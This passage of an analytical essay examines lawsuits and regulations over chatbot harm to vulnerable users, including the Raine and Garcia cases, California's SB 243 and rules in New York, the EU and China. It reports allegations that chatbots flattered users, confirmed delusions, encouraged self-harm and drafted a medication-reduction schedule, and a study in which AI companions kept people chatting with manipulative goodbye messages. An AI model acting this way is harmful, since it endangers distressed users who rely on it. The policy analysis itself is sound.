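The copyright comparison shows that OpenAI knew how to build a firm refusal, but not that ending the conversation is the safest response to a suicidal user. Someone who can't get a song lyric is in no danger when the chat stops, while a suicidal user might be. The allegation about dangerous information is a stronger basis for a design defect claim, because a chatbot can withhold that information and keep talking. The rise in Adam's use is harder to interpret, because worsening distress could also have made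 him write more.

In the failure-to-warn claim, Adam's family argues that adequate warnings would have let his parents prevent or monitor his use. This is more plausible than expecting a teenager in crisis to act on a warning, but it assumes that his parents would have seen the warning and known how he was using the product.

### How OpenAI answered

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats.

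In its filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also argued that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says he broke its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for self-harm and getting around its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

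The conversations as a whole are hard to call "unforeseeable". If the family is right about the May 2024 instructions, OpenAI had already planned for users who talk about suicide. A rule against such use in the terms of service is also a kind of warning, which a person in crisis is unlikely to obey.

OpenAI has a better argument about attempts to get around its safeguards, because no company can foresee and block every one. Device regulators would ask whether the company could reasonably have added further controls. Under that standard, the company is responsible for an easy workaround that many people use, but may not be responsible for a rare and elaborate one.

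Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle the question of causation, because suicide has many causes and a product can worsen an existing danger. The family still has to show that a different design would probably have changed the outcome. The referrals are relevant but not decisive, because counting them doesn't show what else the chatbot wrote.

These claims and defences remain unproven. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) placed the case in a coordinated proceeding with 11 others and paused them all until a judge was assigned to manage them. OpenAI supported the coordination and the Raines opposed it. In October, lawyers expected four new cases to join the proceeding (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

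### Character.AI and the newer cases

The most important ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, which she filed after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its app was a service rather than a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In 2025, Judge Anne Conway let product liability claims go ahead (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it.

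At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had contributed to the death. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026 on largely undisclosed terms, so the case will not go to a jury.

Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing time limit or age check but harder to apply to sycophancy, which comes from how a company trains its model but reaches the user only as words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a court that counted defaults, reinforcement loops and missing safeguards as design, which suggests that sycophancy could count too.

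Several newer cases concern adults. Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery, is a plaintiff in the coordinated proceeding. In July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. If courts accept such claims, companies will have to design for vulnerable adults as well as minors.

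Another case looks more like a use error. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents sued OpenAI in October 2026 because ChatGPT had allegedly drawn up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine. A safer design would refuse to write the schedule, explain that stopping the medicine can be dangerous and help the user prepare questions for her doctor, rather than just add a disclaimer telling her to check with one.

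Foreseeability is harder to establish when the user harms someone else. A suit filed in May 2026 alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a separate case about a man who killed his mother and himself, a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the suit. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling concerned overlap with the state cases, so it does little to settle whether OpenAI was responsible.

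State governments are also suing. Bernard and Hendrix explain that on 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general accused OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state can challenge a false safety claim without proving what led to a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raine case. But a company could respond by advertising more honestly and leaving the product unchanged. The states also complain about sycophancy and imitation of human emotion, which better advertising would not fix.

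### California's SB 243

A statute can require protection before the harm that usually prompts a lawsuit. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. A general chatbot may well fall within the definition if people can use it as a friend.

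| Provision | Duty | How it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis protocol | Have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | Changes the product, but the user still has to follow the referral | Good for putting dangerous things out of reach; weaker for referrals |
| Disclosure | Tell users the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and warn that companions may not suit some minors | Informs | May help confused users; adds little for people who already know |
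| Reminders for known minors | At least every three hours, suggest a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human | Informs | Weak, with possible harm to isolated users |
| Sexual content for known minors | Take reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual acts | Changes the product | ChatGPT's refusal of explicit role play held up in tests |
| Annual reports from July 2027 | Report the number of crisis referrals and describe the protocols | Informs the state and the public | Counts referrals, not missed crises |
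| Right to sue | Pay injured users their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees | Gives companies a reason to comply | Works only if users discover the violation |

The crisis protocol is the most important provision, but its explicit minimum is low. A company could meet it by referring users to outside help, even if it did nothing more for a user who refused. In the September 2026 test by Nepal and colleagues, all 17 chatbots already recommended outside help to a suicidal user.

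The reminders may also never reach a teenager who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night. The extra duties apply only when the operator "knows" that the user is a minor, which could discourage a company from finding out. It is unclear whether a prediction that someone is probably 15 counts as knowledge.

Missed reminders are easy to count, however. If a court treated each one as a separate violation, an injured teenager who should have seen 50 reminders but saw none could claim at least $50,000. A dangerous conversation that included one referral might involve no violation. The reminder requirement may therefore be both the easiest part of the law to enforce and the part with the weakest evidence behind it.

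The reports have a similar problem. A company that reports two million referrals might have found nearly every user in crisis, or it might have missed half of them and wrongly flagged many other users, such as people writing novels. The number would be much more useful if the company also reported the results of a human check on a random sample of conversations.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have changed products more. According to a committee analysis from the California Legislature, it prohibited reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular audits by independent third parties. The enacted law includes neither measure. An industry coalition led by TechNet opposed the bill, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, among the bill's opponents.

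### New York and other states

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York enacted an AI companion law before California did. The New York law also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must tell all users, adults as well as minors, that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

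It makes sense to cover adults, such as the 76-year-old man who believed that a Meta chatbot was a real woman. But a reminder is weaker than a ban on chatbots claiming to be real people, because it only works if the user believes it over the chatbot.

In August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. The rule doesn't rely on users to judge whether a chatbot is a competent therapist. It may protect people from products that promise treatment they can't deliver, but someone who can't find or afford a therapist may turn to a general chatbot instead. The law's benefit depends on how many people do this and how well the chatbot responds to them.

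### The EU and China

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A warning doesn't make such a product legal, so the company has to change or withdraw it. The experiment on AI companions' replies to goodbyes gives some support for such a rule. Manipulative messages kept people in the chat, although the experiment did not show significant harm.

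The ban fits lasting vulnerabilities better than temporary ones. It could protect an elderly user or someone with a psychotic disorder, but probably not a healthy adult in a moment of rage. It also targets exploitation, so a chatbot that clumsily confirms a delusion may not violate it.

The EU AI Act's risk-management rules resemble the safety engineering of medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. They must also address risks through design first and information for users last. Evidence on warnings and approval prompts supports this order. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. General chatbots and companion apps are usually not high-risk systems, so the rules will mostly not cover the products people turn to in distress.

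In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services that would require much more direct intervention. If a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the provider would have to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Users would also see a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and providers could not obstruct anyone who wanted to leave.

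A human takeover is a form of warm handoff, which some evidence from clinics supports, but it would be expensive for a large service. If 1.8 million users a week needed one and each took twenty minutes, the company would need about 15,000 full-time staff, even with no false alarms. Under the draft, providers would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, which requires a lot of monitoring. Contacting a guardian carries the same risks as alerts to parents.

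### Side effects of liability and regulation

A rule that requires a specific measure may entrench a weak one, because a company that has built a three-hour reminder to comply with the law has less reason to test whether something else works better. SB 243 partly avoids this, because its duties add to those in other laws and a company that complies can still face a product liability claim. Legislators can also revise their rules, and in July 2026 they were considering a bill to amend the section with the crisis and reminder duties, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

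Liability can also push companies towards hard stops. Suppose that of every 100,000 users in crisis, 30 would come to serious harm after a hard stop and 20 after a supportive conversation. If lawyers can connect 3 of those 30 cases to the chatbot, but 10 of the 20, the hard stop leads to fewer lawsuits. A company that considered only its legal risk would then choose the more harmful design. The Raine family's demand for automatic shutdowns adds to this pressure.

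Courts can reduce the distortion by weighing the benefits of continued conversation against a design's risks. Legislators could go further and give legal protection to companies that follow agreed guidelines, as Kaveladze and colleagues propose. This protection should depend on independent tests of whole conversations and on publishing the failures. Otherwise, it would reward companies just for having the right written policy.

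Rules about what a chatbot may write also burden speech. Character Technologies warned in the Garcia case that liability would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. This concern is serious for a novelist writing about suicide or a patient who wants to discuss it frankly. It is a much weaker objection to an undo period, a delay on large payments or a limit on deletion, because these restrict what the software does and leave people free to say and read what they like.

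Lawsuits intrude on privacy, as safeguards do. To prove what a chatbot contributed to a death, a family may have to let the company's lawyers, and perhaps the public, read the dead person's most private conversations. OpenAI submitted Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, and his family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. According to Futurism, OpenAI's lawyers also asked for a list of the people who attended his funeral. Some families will decide not to sue rather than go through this, so companies may never face claims over some of the harm their products contribute to.
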